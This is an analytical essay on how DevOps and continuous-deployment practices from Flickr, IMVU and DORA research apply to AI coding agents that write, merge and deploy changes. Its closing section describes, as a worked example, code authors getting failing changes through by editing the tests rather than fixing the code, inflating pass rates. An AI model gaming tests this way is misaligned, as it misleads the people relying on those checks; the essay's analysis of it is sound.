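# What DevOps and continuous deployment teach about adopting autonomous software agents

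## How software moved from rare releases to continuous deployment

DevOps is a movement in the software industry to join development, which writes software, with operations, which runs it. Most companies once kept the two apart. The movement took shape around 2009 at web companies whose engineers wanted to update their sites many times a day instead of a few times a year. Its supporters share tools and duties across the two jobs and prefer many small changes to a few large ones. A change here means any alteration to the code, configuration, data or permissions of production, the live system that users depend on. Continuous deployment takes the idea furthest by sending every change that passes a set of automated checks to production without a separate human decision.

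Since 2025, AI agents have begun to make such changes too. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task on its own through many steps, such as editing code, running commands or calling a cloud provider's interface. Agents now write, merge and deploy a large share of changes, and many engineers expect the habits their profession learned after 2009 to keep this safe. Whether they are right depends on why those habits worked for people.

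### Two departments with opposite incentives

In the older arrangement, a company paid its developers to add features and its operations staff to keep the system stable and fast. Each group could meet its own goal while making the other's harder to meet. A developer who finished a feature on time had done the job, even if the feature later crashed a server and operations had to fix it in the middle of the night. Operations engineers could do their job by blocking the feature, since an unchanged system seldom breaks in new ways.

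*10 deploys per day* (Allspaw and Hammond, 2009) describes the resulting stalemate as circular. Operations staff say no to everything because the site breaks unexpectedly. It breaks unexpectedly because nobody tells them anything, and nobody tells them anything because they say no to everything.

Refusing changes did not remove the risk, because the finished work piled up. A reader later described how the problem worsens, in a reply to a letter about John Allspaw's years in operations that Allspaw had published on his blog, Kitchen Soap. Operations staff ask for a long test of a frozen version. As the product grows, the test takes longer, more features accumulate behind it, and they are all released together. If a release with fifty changes fails, the fault could lie in any one of them or in any of the 1,225 pairs among them. Engineers know where to look first when a release contains only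 one change, even if the fault lies in how that change interacts with older code.

### The Flickr talk

Allspaw managed operations at Flickr, a photo-sharing site owned by Yahoo. On 23 June 2009, he and Paul Hammond, a colleague from the development side, spoke at Velocity, a conference for people who run large websites. Flickr then held three billion photos. Its staff deployed new code more than ten times a day, which many listeners thought was reckless. In *Dev and Ops Cooperation at Velocity 2009*, Hammond (2009) modestly described the subject as making many changes "without breaking it too often".

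Allspaw and Hammond argued that operations and development both exist to enable the business, and that the business requires change, even though change is the root cause of most outages. They chose to let change happen as often as needed and work on making each change less risky, rather than discourage change for the sake of stability.

Their slides included no data for the premise about outages, but Google engineer Benjamin Treynor Sloss wrote in the company's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* that roughly 70% of outages came from changes to a live system.

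The remedy had two halves, tools and culture. The tools were these:

1. Automated infrastructure. Programs such as Chef and Puppet set up servers from written instructions, in place of an administrator typing commands. Allspaw and Hammond recommended this to any team that could adopt only one tool.
2. Shared version control. Developers and operations staff keep their work in one system that records every edit, so everyone knows where to look.
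3. One-step build and deploy. A single action turns the current code into the running site, and a log records who did it, when, and what changed.
4. Feature flags. A flag is a switch in running software that turns a feature on or off without a new deployment. At Flickr it was one line of configuration, which the code checked before it ran the feature.
5. Shared metrics. Both groups watch the same graphs, including measurements from inside the application, and some programs adjust themselves to the readings.
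6. Chat robots. Programs post alerts and deployment logs into the chat rooms where the staff talk.

The fourth tool, switches for turning features on and off, made the others much more useful. Makers of desktop software had to keep repairing the old numbered versions they had sold, but a website has only the live version. Flickr's developers therefore all worked on the same shared code and shipped it constantly, using the switches to hide unfinished features.

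The fifth went further than graphs. In Kitchen Soap's *Deployment is just a part of dev/ops cooperation, not the whole thing*, from December 2009, Allspaw described background jobs that checked the state of the database before they ran. If the database had too many connections open or had lost its backup partner, the job stopped and returned to the queue. Programs were therefore already acting automatically on live systems when DevOps began, though they could do only the few things their authors had foreseen.

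The four cultural habits were respect, trust, a healthy attitude about failure, and avoiding blame. Each came with duties. Respect meant that before a change went out, the developer had to tell operations which metrics would move, what the risks were, what trouble would look like, and what the team would do about it. According to the slides, this meant the developer had to work out the answers first. Trust meant sharing emergency instructions and giving developers access to the live systems.

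The healthy attitude was to expect failure, because a team intent on preventing it neglects its ability to respond. Teams were therefore to hold fire drills that included junior staff, according to dev2ops' *10+ Deploys Per Day* (2009). Allspaw and Hammond illustrated the effect of blame by comparing two timelines of an outage. In one, people first find fault and protect themselves, which delays the repair, while in the other they go straight to working out what happened.

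Most of this list limits the damage from failures, and much less of it prevents them. In a letter to Yahoo's engineering executives in late 2009, Allspaw explained that small, frequent changes let everyone involved see what caused an outage. Anyone on the staff could open a web page and find the time of a change, its author and the exact lines changed. A team that can find and reverse a fault in minutes can tolerate a fair number of faults, as long as they arrive slowly enough for someone to deal with each and none does lasting damage before it is reversed.

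### From a talk to a profession

The movement got its name within months. Patrick Debois, a Belgian consultant, organised the first DevOpsDays in Ghent in October 2009, and by December Allspaw was writing about "Dev/Ops" as a label that some people had begun to use. He was pleased, but the new community talked mostly about deployment, and he thought it mattered more how developers and operations staff understood each other's responsibilities once the code was live. Amazon had already gone further with the rule "you build it, you run it". Etsy, where Allspaw went next, became known for its blameless postmortems, which are written analyses of how the system allowed an incident, done without punishing the person involved.

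Jez Humble and David Farley gave the technical side its standard form in their 2010 book *Continuous Delivery*. The book centers on the deployment pipeline, a fixed series of automated stages that every change must pass before it reaches production. A change that passes them all is ready for users, at least by the criteria those stages test.

Google had meanwhile developed a similar approach independently. From 2003 it hired software engineers to run its services and called the discipline site reliability engineering. Its best-known contribution is the error budget, the amount of failure a service may have in a period before its team must slow or stop changes. The budget replaced the old quarrel between developers and operations staff with a number both could use. Researchers later reported that teams that deployed often also tended to have stable systems, and this finding did much to make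 frequent deployment ordinary practice beyond web companies.

### One change, from editor to users

Three terms describe how much of the release process a team has automated. In continuous integration, developers merge their work into the shared code at least daily, and a server builds and tests the result each time. Continuous delivery automates the rest of the pipeline so that the software is always ready to release, but a person still decides when to release it. In continuous deployment, the release is automatic too.

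Deployment installs new code in production, and release makes its features available to users. Flickr's method depended on keeping the two steps separate.

Suppose a developer is redesigning the home page of a photo site. She edits the code and tries it on her own machine. Then she opens a pull request, which submits the change for checks and review before it enters the shared code. A server builds the software and runs the automated tests, while a colleague reads the change and may ask for revisions. Once the tests pass and the colleague approves, she merges the change into the shared code. Under continuous deployment, no one has to approve the code after the merge.

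The pipeline now installs the new version, often as a canary release, which gives the change to a small share of servers or users first. It compares the results with the rest before releasing the change more widely. If errors rise, the pipeline or an engineer performs a rollback, which returns the system to its previous working state. Releasing the change in stages limits its blast radius, or how much of the system or how many users one faulty change can harm.

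Flickr built its redesigned home page behind a feature flag that stayed off until launch, so users couldn't see the new page. The redesign was going to multiply database calls by about ten. Ten days before the launch, Flickr's engineers began what Allspaw called a dark launch, in which the live site made all the new database calls for real visitors and discarded the results. The engineers could raise or lower the share of traffic that triggered these calls, so they learned how the databases handled the load without visitors noticing. To launch the page, they only had to turn the flag on.

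Other features raised doubts about behaviour rather than load, and Flickr turned those on for its own staff first. Allspaw estimated that about 95% of the features launched over five years went to staff long before they went to everyone. If doubts remained, the team gradually raised the percentage of members who could use the feature.

Two of Allspaw's cases show how much this supposedly automatic process still relied on human judgement. He delayed the launch of Flickr Video for some hours because of a networking problem, although its code had been on the servers for months. Operations, like other groups, kept a "go or no-go" vote on launches even while deployments ran freely. The other case was a feature for tagging people in photos. A dark launch could not test it properly because the data it needed did not exist yet, so Flickr's architect listed by hand every part that might overload something,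 how likely that was, and how to turn the part off.

### How much of this path agents now cover

Earlier AI coding tools finished the line a developer was typing. *Agentic Much?* (2026) dates the arrival of coding agents to the first half of 2025 and explains that an agent can take a task description and produce the whole pull request. In the example above, it would make the edits, run the tests, fix any failures, and answer the reviewer's comments. With the right permissions, it can also merge and deploy the change, watch for errors, and start a repair.

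Nobody has a single figure for the share of the world's software changes that agents make, and the available figures measure different things. *Agentic Much?* counts projects rather than changes. It searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, for the traces agents leave, and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted an agent by 21 February 2026. An earlier version of the paper, which used a slightly different set of projects, estimated 16% to 23%.

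A count of pull requests is a more direct measure. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), with data to 1 December, sampled 1,990 of the most recent public pull requests on GitHub and found an agent's mark on 17.8%. A separate count, covering all of October and 32 programming languages, found 30.1%. The gap shows how unsettled the counting is. Both figures are likely too low for public code, because some agents work under the developer's own name and leave no mark. Neither count covers companies' private code.

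The shares reported inside companies are higher, but they measure lines of code. *AI in engineering* (2026), by DX, which sells measurement tools to engineering departments, reports that AI wrote more than half of the code its customers merged. Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that its developers review the AI-generated code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Such totals can include lines that a developer accepted from an autocomplete tool, so they don't show how many changes an agent completed from start to finish.

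In June 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, announced that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from less than 3% six months earlier. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) points out that this total includes previews, which are temporary copies of a site that let someone look at a proposed change before merging it. Agents produce a great many previews, so the figure is weak evidence about what reaches the public, though it is good evidence that agents start a large share of the work on Vercel.

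People still do quite a lot of the work at AI laboratories. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's model of that name, found that some parts of AI research and development were becoming automated, but that humans remained involved and the work as a whole had not sped up significantly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work. Yet people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

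Steering an agent while it works is different from checking its finished work, and on public GitHub that check is often missing. Amplifying examined 268 agent pull requests that maintainers or the agents themselves merged in July and August 2026, excluding small personal projects. A human other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. Someone may have steered the agent closely throughout some of the rest, but a public record cannot show that.

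More code has also not led to proportionately more software use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that the gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing it, which they attribute to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Roughly, when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to people, producers raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only 0.25%, because the two are mostly complements. Across four app marketplaces, they saw moderately more new apps but no rise in total use. Some of the human bottlenecks are surely waste, but others may be the reviews and launch decisions that the Flickr method relied on, and a company will want to distinguish between them before removing any for speed.

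### The argument by analogy

The argument for relying on DevOps is that DevOps made frequent changes safe and an agent's change is like any other, so the same practices will make agents safe.

A company that already has automated tests, feature flags and good records of its changes is better placed to adopt agents than one that deploys by hand and learns of failures from its customers. Tests run the same way whoever wrote the code, and a flag can turn off an agent's feature as easily as a person's. The records that let Flickr's staff trace an outage to a line of code are just as useful when an agent wrote the line.

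Microsoft's *DevOps Playbook for the Agentic Era* (2026) argues that existing DevOps practices are necessary for adopting coding agents but not sufficient. Microsoft, which sells coding agents, treats automated pipelines, tests, monitoring and required reviews as prerequisites because agents "do not magically fix broken engineering practices. They scale them." It says that a pipeline that ships whatever passes its tests works when a person who understands the business has weighed the trade-offs of every change, but that this judgement is missing when an agent writes the code, and the pipeline was not designed to provide it.

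Allspaw's letter, written sixteen years earlier, supports Microsoft on this point. He credited Flickr's safety in part to an "institutionalized fear of degradation and outage" among the people making changes. He also insisted that developers, not operations, had invented the flags and dark launches because they felt protective of the site, and he doubted that the same tools would have worked as well if operations had built them. If he is right, a company that gives these tools to agents has copied the tools but not the protectiveness that helped make them work. An agent can list the risks of a change when instructed to, but only evidence can show whether it does so with anything like the care of someone who may be woken up if the change fails.

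The second step is less well supported than its familiarity suggests. Flickr's record comes from people who were proud of their work, and it has no comparison group. Flickr was also a photo site, where the usual harm was a page that failed to load. Allspaw did not claim more for the record than this. He told the executives that Flickr deployed often "because it was right for Flickr to do so".

Even with both steps granted, the conclusion follows only where the conditions that made the practices work for people still hold. Human teams met most of these conditions without having to state them. Practice by practice, they are:

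- Small, frequent changes: faults do not multiply with the volume of changes.
- Automated tests: the checks are independent of the author of the code.
- Human approval and code review: reviewers keep pace with what they must read.
- Feature flags: a switch covers the risky path.
- Canary releases: harm shows early, in a small sample.
- Rollback: the team can undo the harm.
- Ownership and on-call duty: someone answers for the result.
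- Error budgets: a good record predicts the future.
- Blameless postmortems: those involved can explain what they did and learn from it.

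## Small, frequent changes and whether speed still goes with stability

Flickr's engineers deployed small changes many times a day, and most other DevOps practices depend on working this way. Rollback, for example, is less useful when a release contains fifty changes, because it removes the good ones along with the bad one. Small batches make software safer, but for a narrower reason than people often assume.

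### The arithmetic of batches

Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault that users will notice. A single release of 50 changes then has a 64% chance of containing at least one fault (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If that release fails, the engineers have 50 changes to check for the cause, whereas they would have only one to check if they had shipped the changes one at a time.

Shipping 50 changes one at a time produces the same expected number of faults as shipping them together: 50 × 0.02, or one. But engineers find each fault sooner and can reverse the change that caused it alone, as at Flickr. A team that ships a big batch can narrow the search by testing half the changes, then half of whichever half contains the fault, and so on, which finds one faulty change among 50 in about six rounds. But this works only if the fault appears reliably in testing and comes from a single change, and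 users have to live with the failure in the meantime unless the team withdraws the whole release.

| | 50 changes in one release | 50 changes, one at a time | 500 changes, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected faults | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that a given release fails | 64% | 2% | 2% |
| Suspects after a failure | 50 | 1 | 1, if the fault shows before the next deployment |

The last column is roughly what agents offer. Ten times the changes at the same fault rate means ten times the faults, so the team would have to cut the rate from 2% to 0.2% to stay at one fault.

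The condition in the last cell also gets harder to meet as volume grows. The number of suspects is the number of changes deployed between the faulty one and the moment someone notices, which is the deployment rate multiplied by the time to detection. A team that deploys once an hour and notices trouble within the hour has one suspect. If agents raise the rate to fifty an hour and detection still takes an hour, the team has fifty suspects, as many as the old release had, even though every change was small. To keep the advantage of small batches, a team that deploys ten times as often has to cut its detection time to a tenth.

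Smith (2026) reports in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits (saved sets of edits) in September 2026, more than five times the previous year's figure. Many commits never reach production, so the number of deployments has probably grown less.

Batch size also distorts the usual measure of safety, the change failure rate, which is the share of deployments that cause a failure needing a fix or a rollback. In the table, the team with one big release can expect a rate of 64%, while the team that ships each change separately can expect 2%, even though both wrote the same code and can expect the same number of faults. A falling change failure rate can therefore mean better code or just smaller releases. To tell which, a team also has to count its failures per month.

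### Evidence from teams of people

Much of the evidence that speed and stability go together comes from a long-running survey. Gene Kim worked on it in 2013 with Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble, and it grew into DORA, a research group that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Kim recalls that companies used to deploy once a year because deployments were so dangerous. The 2013 results showed that deploying several times a day was not a crazy idea, and that reliability seemed to require smaller, far more frequent deployments.

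DORA now uses five measures. Three describe throughput:

- lead time, from committing a change to running it in production
- deployment frequency
- the time a team needs to recover from a failed deployment

The other two metrics, the change failure rate and the rework rate, describe instability. The rework rate is the share of deployments that are unplanned fixes for bugs that users encountered. Because DORA counts recovery time as throughput, its instability score reflects how often deployments go wrong but not how long the problems last.

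Most of the nearly 5,000 people who answered the 2025 survey work in organisations that deploy far less often than Flickr did. Only 16% said their organisation deployed on demand, several times a day, while 55% said it deployed less than once a week. The 2% fault rate in the example above is also lower than most respondents reported. Only 8.5% put their change failure rate at 2% or less, and 38% put it above 16%.

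DORA sorted respondents into seven groups using eight factors, including throughput, instability and burnout. Two groups, together about 40% of respondents, scored well on both speed and stability. DORA takes this as strong evidence that the trade-off between the two "is a myth". Another group, 10% of the sample, struggled with both. But 15% were stable and rather slow, so stability does not depend on speed.

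The groups prove that a team can be fast and stable at once, which many managers thought impossible in 2013, but not that speeding up makes a team more stable. Good automated tests, or software whose parts can be deployed separately, could make a team both faster and more stable. Some of the correlation also comes simply from release size, since teams that deploy often tend to make small releases, and a small release is less likely to fail than a large one built from the same code.

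Each answer is also one person's estimate for a whole application or organisation. DORA's report mentions a study by the research organisation METR in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, while the developers believed they had become 20% more efficient.

*Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) avoids some of these problems because it draws on records from two very different companies. OANDA is an online currency-trading firm, so the study partly answers the objection that continuous deployment suits only sites where failures do little harm. At Facebook, the engineering team grew 20-fold and the code 50-fold without reducing productivity or quality. The number of critical issues arising from deployments stayed almost constant regardless of how many deployments there were.

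That finding is the best evidence that faults need not increase with the number of changes, a condition this practice depends on. If serious faults held steady while deployments rose, the rate of serious faults per deployment must have fallen. However, several of the study's authors had worked at the two companies, and it has no comparison company that kept releasing infrequently.

A bigger problem for the analogy with agents is that Facebook's volume of changes grew because the company hired more engineers. With twenty times as many engineers writing changes, there were also twenty times as many people to understand them and notice when one caused problems. Output per engineer stayed roughly steady, so nobody had to keep track of many more changes than before. Agents increase the number of changes without adding people, and Facebook's record does not cover that case.

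### DORA's results on AI

DORA first measured the effect of AI on delivery in detail in 2024. It estimated that for every 25% increase in AI adoption, throughput fell by 1.5% and instability rose by 7.2%. Kim called this mystery "the DORA 2024 anomaly". DORA suspected that batch size was partly responsible, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code at once and larger batches are harder to review.

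In the 2025 survey, run that June and July, 90% of respondents used AI at work. People who relied more on AI now reported higher throughput, so half of the anomaly had gone, but they still reported more instability. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025), a summary by the group's lead, describes the result as faster delivery, "often at the cost of stability if your foundation isn't solid". Nathen Harvey told TechTarget that he was not surprised to see throughput improve first, because organisations always feel pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

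This result calls for caution because of both its size and its subject. DORA measured AI adoption by asking respondents how much they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they met a problem. It then compared people with similar traits, environments and processes but different levels of adoption. The differences are small, all within a fifth of a standard deviation on DORA's chart. DORA also notes that it now prefers to speak of comparisons instead of effects, because it cannot be sure what causes what.

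In the same survey, 61% of respondents said they never used AI in agent mode, where it works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight. The link between AI use and instability therefore comes largely from people who used chatbots and code completion in mid-2025. It is a reason to worry about agents, but it is little help in estimating how large the effect would be when an agent writes, merges and deploys a change by itself.

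DORA found no sign that the usual harm from instability was weaker among people with high AI adoption. Instability still went with worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing a version of one defence of the trade, that instability matters less if AI also speeds up repairs. On that view, a team that breaks things twice as often but fixes them in a quarter of the time might leave its users better off.

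DORA also measured batch size by the number of lines in the latest change, the number of changes in a typical release, and the time a developer needs for one task. Where batches were small, AI adoption was more strongly linked to product performance and was associated with less friction at work, but its benefit to individual effectiveness was slightly smaller. DORA attributes this to people feeling effective when AI gives them a large amount of code quickly. If so, developers who use agents have a personal incentive to make big changes, even though their team bears the drawbacks.

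In May 2026 DORA published a report on the financial return from AI. According to the podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), the report describes a "J curve" in which productivity dips for the first one to three months and then climbs. According to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), the change failure rate in DORA's model rises from 5% to 6% after adoption.

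A rise of one percentage point in the failure rate can add a lot of work if a team also deploys more often. At a 5% failure rate, a team making 100 deployments a month would have had five failures. If it now makes 150 at a 6% rate, it has nine, an increase of 80%. The failure rate is a modelled figure, and the 50% growth in deployments is only an illustration.

### What the companies that sell the tools have measured

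Surveys record what people believe about their work. Several companies have records of the work itself, because their products collect data from engineering tools or run automated tests, but these companies also sell remedies for the problems they find.

The most widely repeated figures come from Faros AI, which sells software for analysing engineering data. It found that developers on teams with high AI adoption completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests. Writers often credit these figures to DORA, which makes one vendor's telemetry look like an independent survey. *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026*, a page by the software vendor Insoftex, makes this mistake and also says DORA's 2025 survey had more than 39,000 respondents, about eight times the real number.

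Together, the two figures imply about 1.6 times as many pull requests per finished task. Faros also found that the average pull request was 154% larger on teams that used AI heavily. The higher count therefore doesn't reflect developers splitting their work into smaller pieces, which could have been an improvement. Those teams were merging more and larger changes, which raises both the expected number of faults and the effort of finding each one.

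The incident figures for 2026 are more alarming and harder to interpret. 7ynk3r reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%, citing DORA's financial report for both. Both figures appear to come from Faros's 2026 telemetry, and neither is among DORA's five survey measures.

The two figures also do not fit together as simple totals. If incidents rose by 60% and incidents per pull request rose by 242%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by about half, but almost every other source shows it rising. The larger figure most likely averages the ratios of many separate teams, so a few teams with very few pull requests can raise it a lot. The rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents is still serious, and it is the better guide to how much extra trouble people had to deal with.

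CircleCI sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, and each run is a workflow. Its report *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) analysed more than 28 million workflows from September 2025 and found that average throughput had grown by 59% in a year, but by 4% for the median team. The median team ran 15% more workflows on feature branches, the working copies where developers or agents try things out, and 7% fewer on the main branch, the shared code from which teams usually deploy.

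Reliability had worsened too. Only 70.8% of main-branch workflows succeeded, the lowest share in over five years and well below the 90% that CircleCI recommends. The typical team took 72 minutes to repair a failed build, 13% longer than a year earlier, although repairs on the main branch had become slightly faster.

Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery*, a critique on a personal blog, that only activity on the main branch fairly measures delivery, because work on feature branches has not reached anyone yet. CircleCI's busiest customer ran about 136,000 workflows a day. If it kept that up for the 28 days of the study, it accounted for roughly 13% of all workflows, so CircleCI's 59% average describes a handful of very large users better than it describes the industry.

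Since then the figures have improved. A July update from CircleCI (2026) reported a main-branch success rate of 76.7% in the second quarter, still below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in CircleCI's newsletter in October (Confident Commit, 2026), reported on more than 22 million workflows from August. Success rates had recovered further from their low, teams were repairing broken main branches sooner, and each workflow ran more checks than before.

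The recovery weakens the claim that more AI code must mean more breakage. It does not contradict the incident figures, because the two sources count different events. A failed build is usually a fault that the tests caught before it reached users, while an incident is a fault that they missed. Builds can pass more often because the code has improved or because the tests have become easier to pass, and CircleCI's percentages don't show which.

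Delivery has not sped up to match. Confident Commit found that the number of workflows active on a typical day had risen since the first quarter by 40% on feature branches and 17% on main. The median main-branch workflow still ran about 1.7 times a day. The newsletter explains the resulting delay with Little's law, a 1961 result by the operations researcher John Little. Under this law, the average time an item spends in a stable system equals the number of items in progress divided by the number finished per unit of time. A team that has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week takes an average of two weeks per change. If agents raise the number in progress to 40 and the team still finishes 10 a week, the average rises to four weeks.

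A change that waits four weeks has to fit into shared code that many other changes have since altered. Some teams that use agents now have a backlog of finished work, as teams did when releases were rare. Much of it is waiting for human review, and these teams will be tempted to clear it in large batches.

### What happened to the agents' pull requests

Vendors' totals mix the work of people and agents, but two academic studies look at agents' pull requests individually. Both use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

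Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents made to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity. Maintainers merged 71% of them. Codex accounts for much of that figure, since it made nearly two-thirds of the requests and had 83% of them merged. The other four agents together had about half of theirs merged. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes, the highest share for any kind of task, compared with 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements.

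The unmerged requests were larger and failed more of the projects' automated checks, but the differences were modest. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged request, the probability that the unmerged one changed more lines was 17 percentage points higher than the probability that it changed fewer (a measure called Cliff's delta). For failed checks, the difference was 24 points. In a separate statistical model, each extra failed check went with about 15% lower odds of merging. Size mattered very little in that model. The coefficient for size works out to about 0.3% lower odds for each thousand added lines, although the paper's text gives the reduction as about 1% for each line.

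The researchers read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests to learn why maintainers had turned them down, though 38 had disappeared. The largest group, 228, had closed without meaningful human attention. Another 142 duplicated earlier submissions, and 99 failed the automated checks. Reviewers found only 34 plainly incorrect or incomplete. One maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs".

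The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of an agent's skill and a better measure of how volume affects a project. Each duplicate is a small burden, but an agent can create one in minutes and a person has to recognise it. The study also cannot count the faults that matter most for production, those in the requests that maintainers accepted.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied that question by following 6,774 merged agent pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars and looking for later pull requests that repaired them. A candidate had to be labelled as a fix, enter the same project within 30 days, and edit at least one of the same files, not counting files that change all the time. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand to separate real repairs from coincidences, and a language model labelled the rest. In a later check, 90% of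 the fixes the model had identified were genuine.

The comparison with people uses a smaller set of merges, because both groups needed a full 30 days of follow-up within the same period. Of 2,012 agent merges, 3.68% needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human merges. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Only 74 agent merges and 95 human merges needed fixes, so the estimate of how much more repair agents' work needed is imprecise.

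Agents and people also tend to get different tasks, and comparing them within one project does not remove that difference. The requests date from the first half of 2025, when agents were far weaker than those of late 2026, so today's ratio may be better, or worse if people now give agents harder work. A follow-up fix repairs code and does not necessarily mean that anything failed in production.

Volume matters more than the ratio. If a project went from merging 100 human requests a month to merging 500 from agents, its follow-up fixes would rise from about two a month to about 18 at the study's rates. Most of that increase comes from the fivefold volume, since even at the human rate, 500 merges would need nearly 12 fixes. Agents wrote about 70% of the fixes to their own merges, which saves people some work, but someone or something still has to check each fix.

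One finding in the study favours small changes. Within a project, and allowing for the number of files, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues read this as a sign of struggle, since a task that takes many rounds before the merge is likely to need more afterwards. A team could use the commit count as a warning and, when an agent has needed twenty attempts, split the task or look at the result closely. Agents can keep changes small when the task allows, but users can still ask for large ones. The paper cites earlier research in which agents' pull requests were smaller and more localised than people's, whereas Faros found the reverse across whole teams.

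### Whether AI amplifies what an organisation already is

DORA summarizes its 2025 findings by calling AI an amplifier, which "magnifies the strengths of high-performing organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones". Consultants and vendors have repeated this so often that the standard advice is now that AI will help organizations that first put their engineering practices in order.

There is some evidence that how much teams gain from AI depends on how they already work. DORA tested 15 capabilities that might make AI more useful, and seven of them, including small batches and good version control, were associated with larger benefits. The clearest case is a focus on users. Teams that had it gained from AI, while in teams that lacked it, higher AI adoption was associated with worse team performance. CircleCI found a similar spread in its data. Over a year, throughput nearly doubled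 at the 95th percentile, rose by 4% at the median and did not measurably change in the bottom quarter.

CircleCI's pattern only partly fits the claim, because an amplifier of dysfunction should have made the weakest teams' results worse. It also comes from comparing the top teams in one year's ranking with the top teams in the next, which may be different teams. A few companies that adopted agents early and heavily would produce the same spread, regardless of how good their engineering was before.

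DORA's survey measured each organisation's practices and its use of AI at the same time, so it cannot show that the practices came first. And when people judge an organisation by how well AI worked there, no result can disprove the claim that AI reveals existing strengths and dysfunction, because they can attribute any outcome to one or the other. A proper test would rate organisations before they adopt agents, predict which will do well, and later compare the predictions with the results.

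DORA links the seven capabilities to better results for individuals, teams, products and whole organisations, and some of them to faster delivery or less friction. But it does not report that any of them weakens the link between AI and instability, and it says that relying on rollbacks does not directly reduce instability. Good internal platforms were associated with more friction for heavy AI users, perhaps because the platforms blocked things those users should not have been doing. The survey supports the view that well-run organisations get more out of AI, but it offers much less evidence that being well run keeps production stable as changes multiply.

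More changes can also hurt a well-run organisation. A team with a 2% fault rate does better than nine in ten of the teams in DORA's survey, but if agents bring it ten times as many changes at that rate, it will have ten times as many faults to find.

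## Automated tests when the author of the code also writes the tests

Under continuous deployment, changes are released if they pass the automated tests, whereas a release manager used to decide. If agents introduce ten times as many faults, the tests have to catch ten times as many. They can do so only if passing them is as reliable a sign that the code works as it was when people wrote the code.

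### How IMVU replaced the release manager

IMVU ran a virtual world where people chatted through animated figures. In February 2009, four months before the Flickr talk, its engineer Timothy Fitz published an account of how the company deployed new code about fifty times a day. Startup Lessons Learned's *Continuous deployment and continuous learning* (2009), a post by a former colleague, reproduces his figures. The tests took nine minutes on 30 to 40 machines, and sending out the code took another six. The two steps overlapped, so IMVU could deploy every nine minutes at busy times.

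DevelopSense's *50 Deployments A Day and The Perpetual Beta* (2009) quotes Fitz explaining why IMVU no longer needed a manual check before each deployment. IMVU's automated test suite had about a thousand test files and used 4.4 hours of machine time per run. For more than an hour of that, the tests clicked through the site in real web browsers and checked what appeared.

The next stage began once the tests had passed. jmason (2009), in *Continuous deployment*, quotes Fitz's description of it:

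1. A developer runs a script that copies the new code to hundreds of servers and records their load, processor use and error counts.
2. The script switches a small group of servers to the new code.
3. A minute later, it measures again. If the figures are worse by a statistically significant amount, it puts the old version back.
4. Otherwise it switches all the servers to the new code and watches them for another five minutes.

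Changes to the database's structure did not go through this system. Applying one could take two days and was hard to undo, so a person reviewed each one.

Once checks are automated, a person has little left to decide. *Continuous Deployment at Instagram* describes a script that proposed a change to deploy and prompted an engineer for approval at each stage. When things were normal, the engineer just answered "yes" a couple of times. Instagram's engineers then let the script supply the answers, at first only while someone watched and later unattended.

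According to STVP's *An argument for continuous deployment* (2024), the transcript of a Stanford talk, the team at IMVU asked after every failure why its defences had missed it, and then strengthened them.

The tests still covered only what someone had thought to test. In DevelopSense, a software tester describes trying IMVU for about 25 minutes while another tester, James Bach, tried it for 15. They found many bugs, including a volume control and a mute button that did nothing. Fitz replied that continuous deployment kept software "regression free", meaning that what used to work still works, but did not by itself make it high quality. IMVU still employed testers to check new features during a planned rollout, but they did not examine every change before it reached production.

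### What a pass is evidence of

A passing test is evidence that code works only if the test would probably have failed on faulty code. Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, of which 200 are faulty, and the tests pass every good change and stop 90% of the faulty ones. Then 820 changes pass, and 20 of them, or 2.4%, are faulty. Now suppose the developers get half of the 180 stopped changes to pass by changing the tests instead of fixing the code. Then 910 changes pass, and 110 of them, or 12%, are faulty. The pass rate rises from 82% to 91%, so anyone who watches only that rate sees an improvement.

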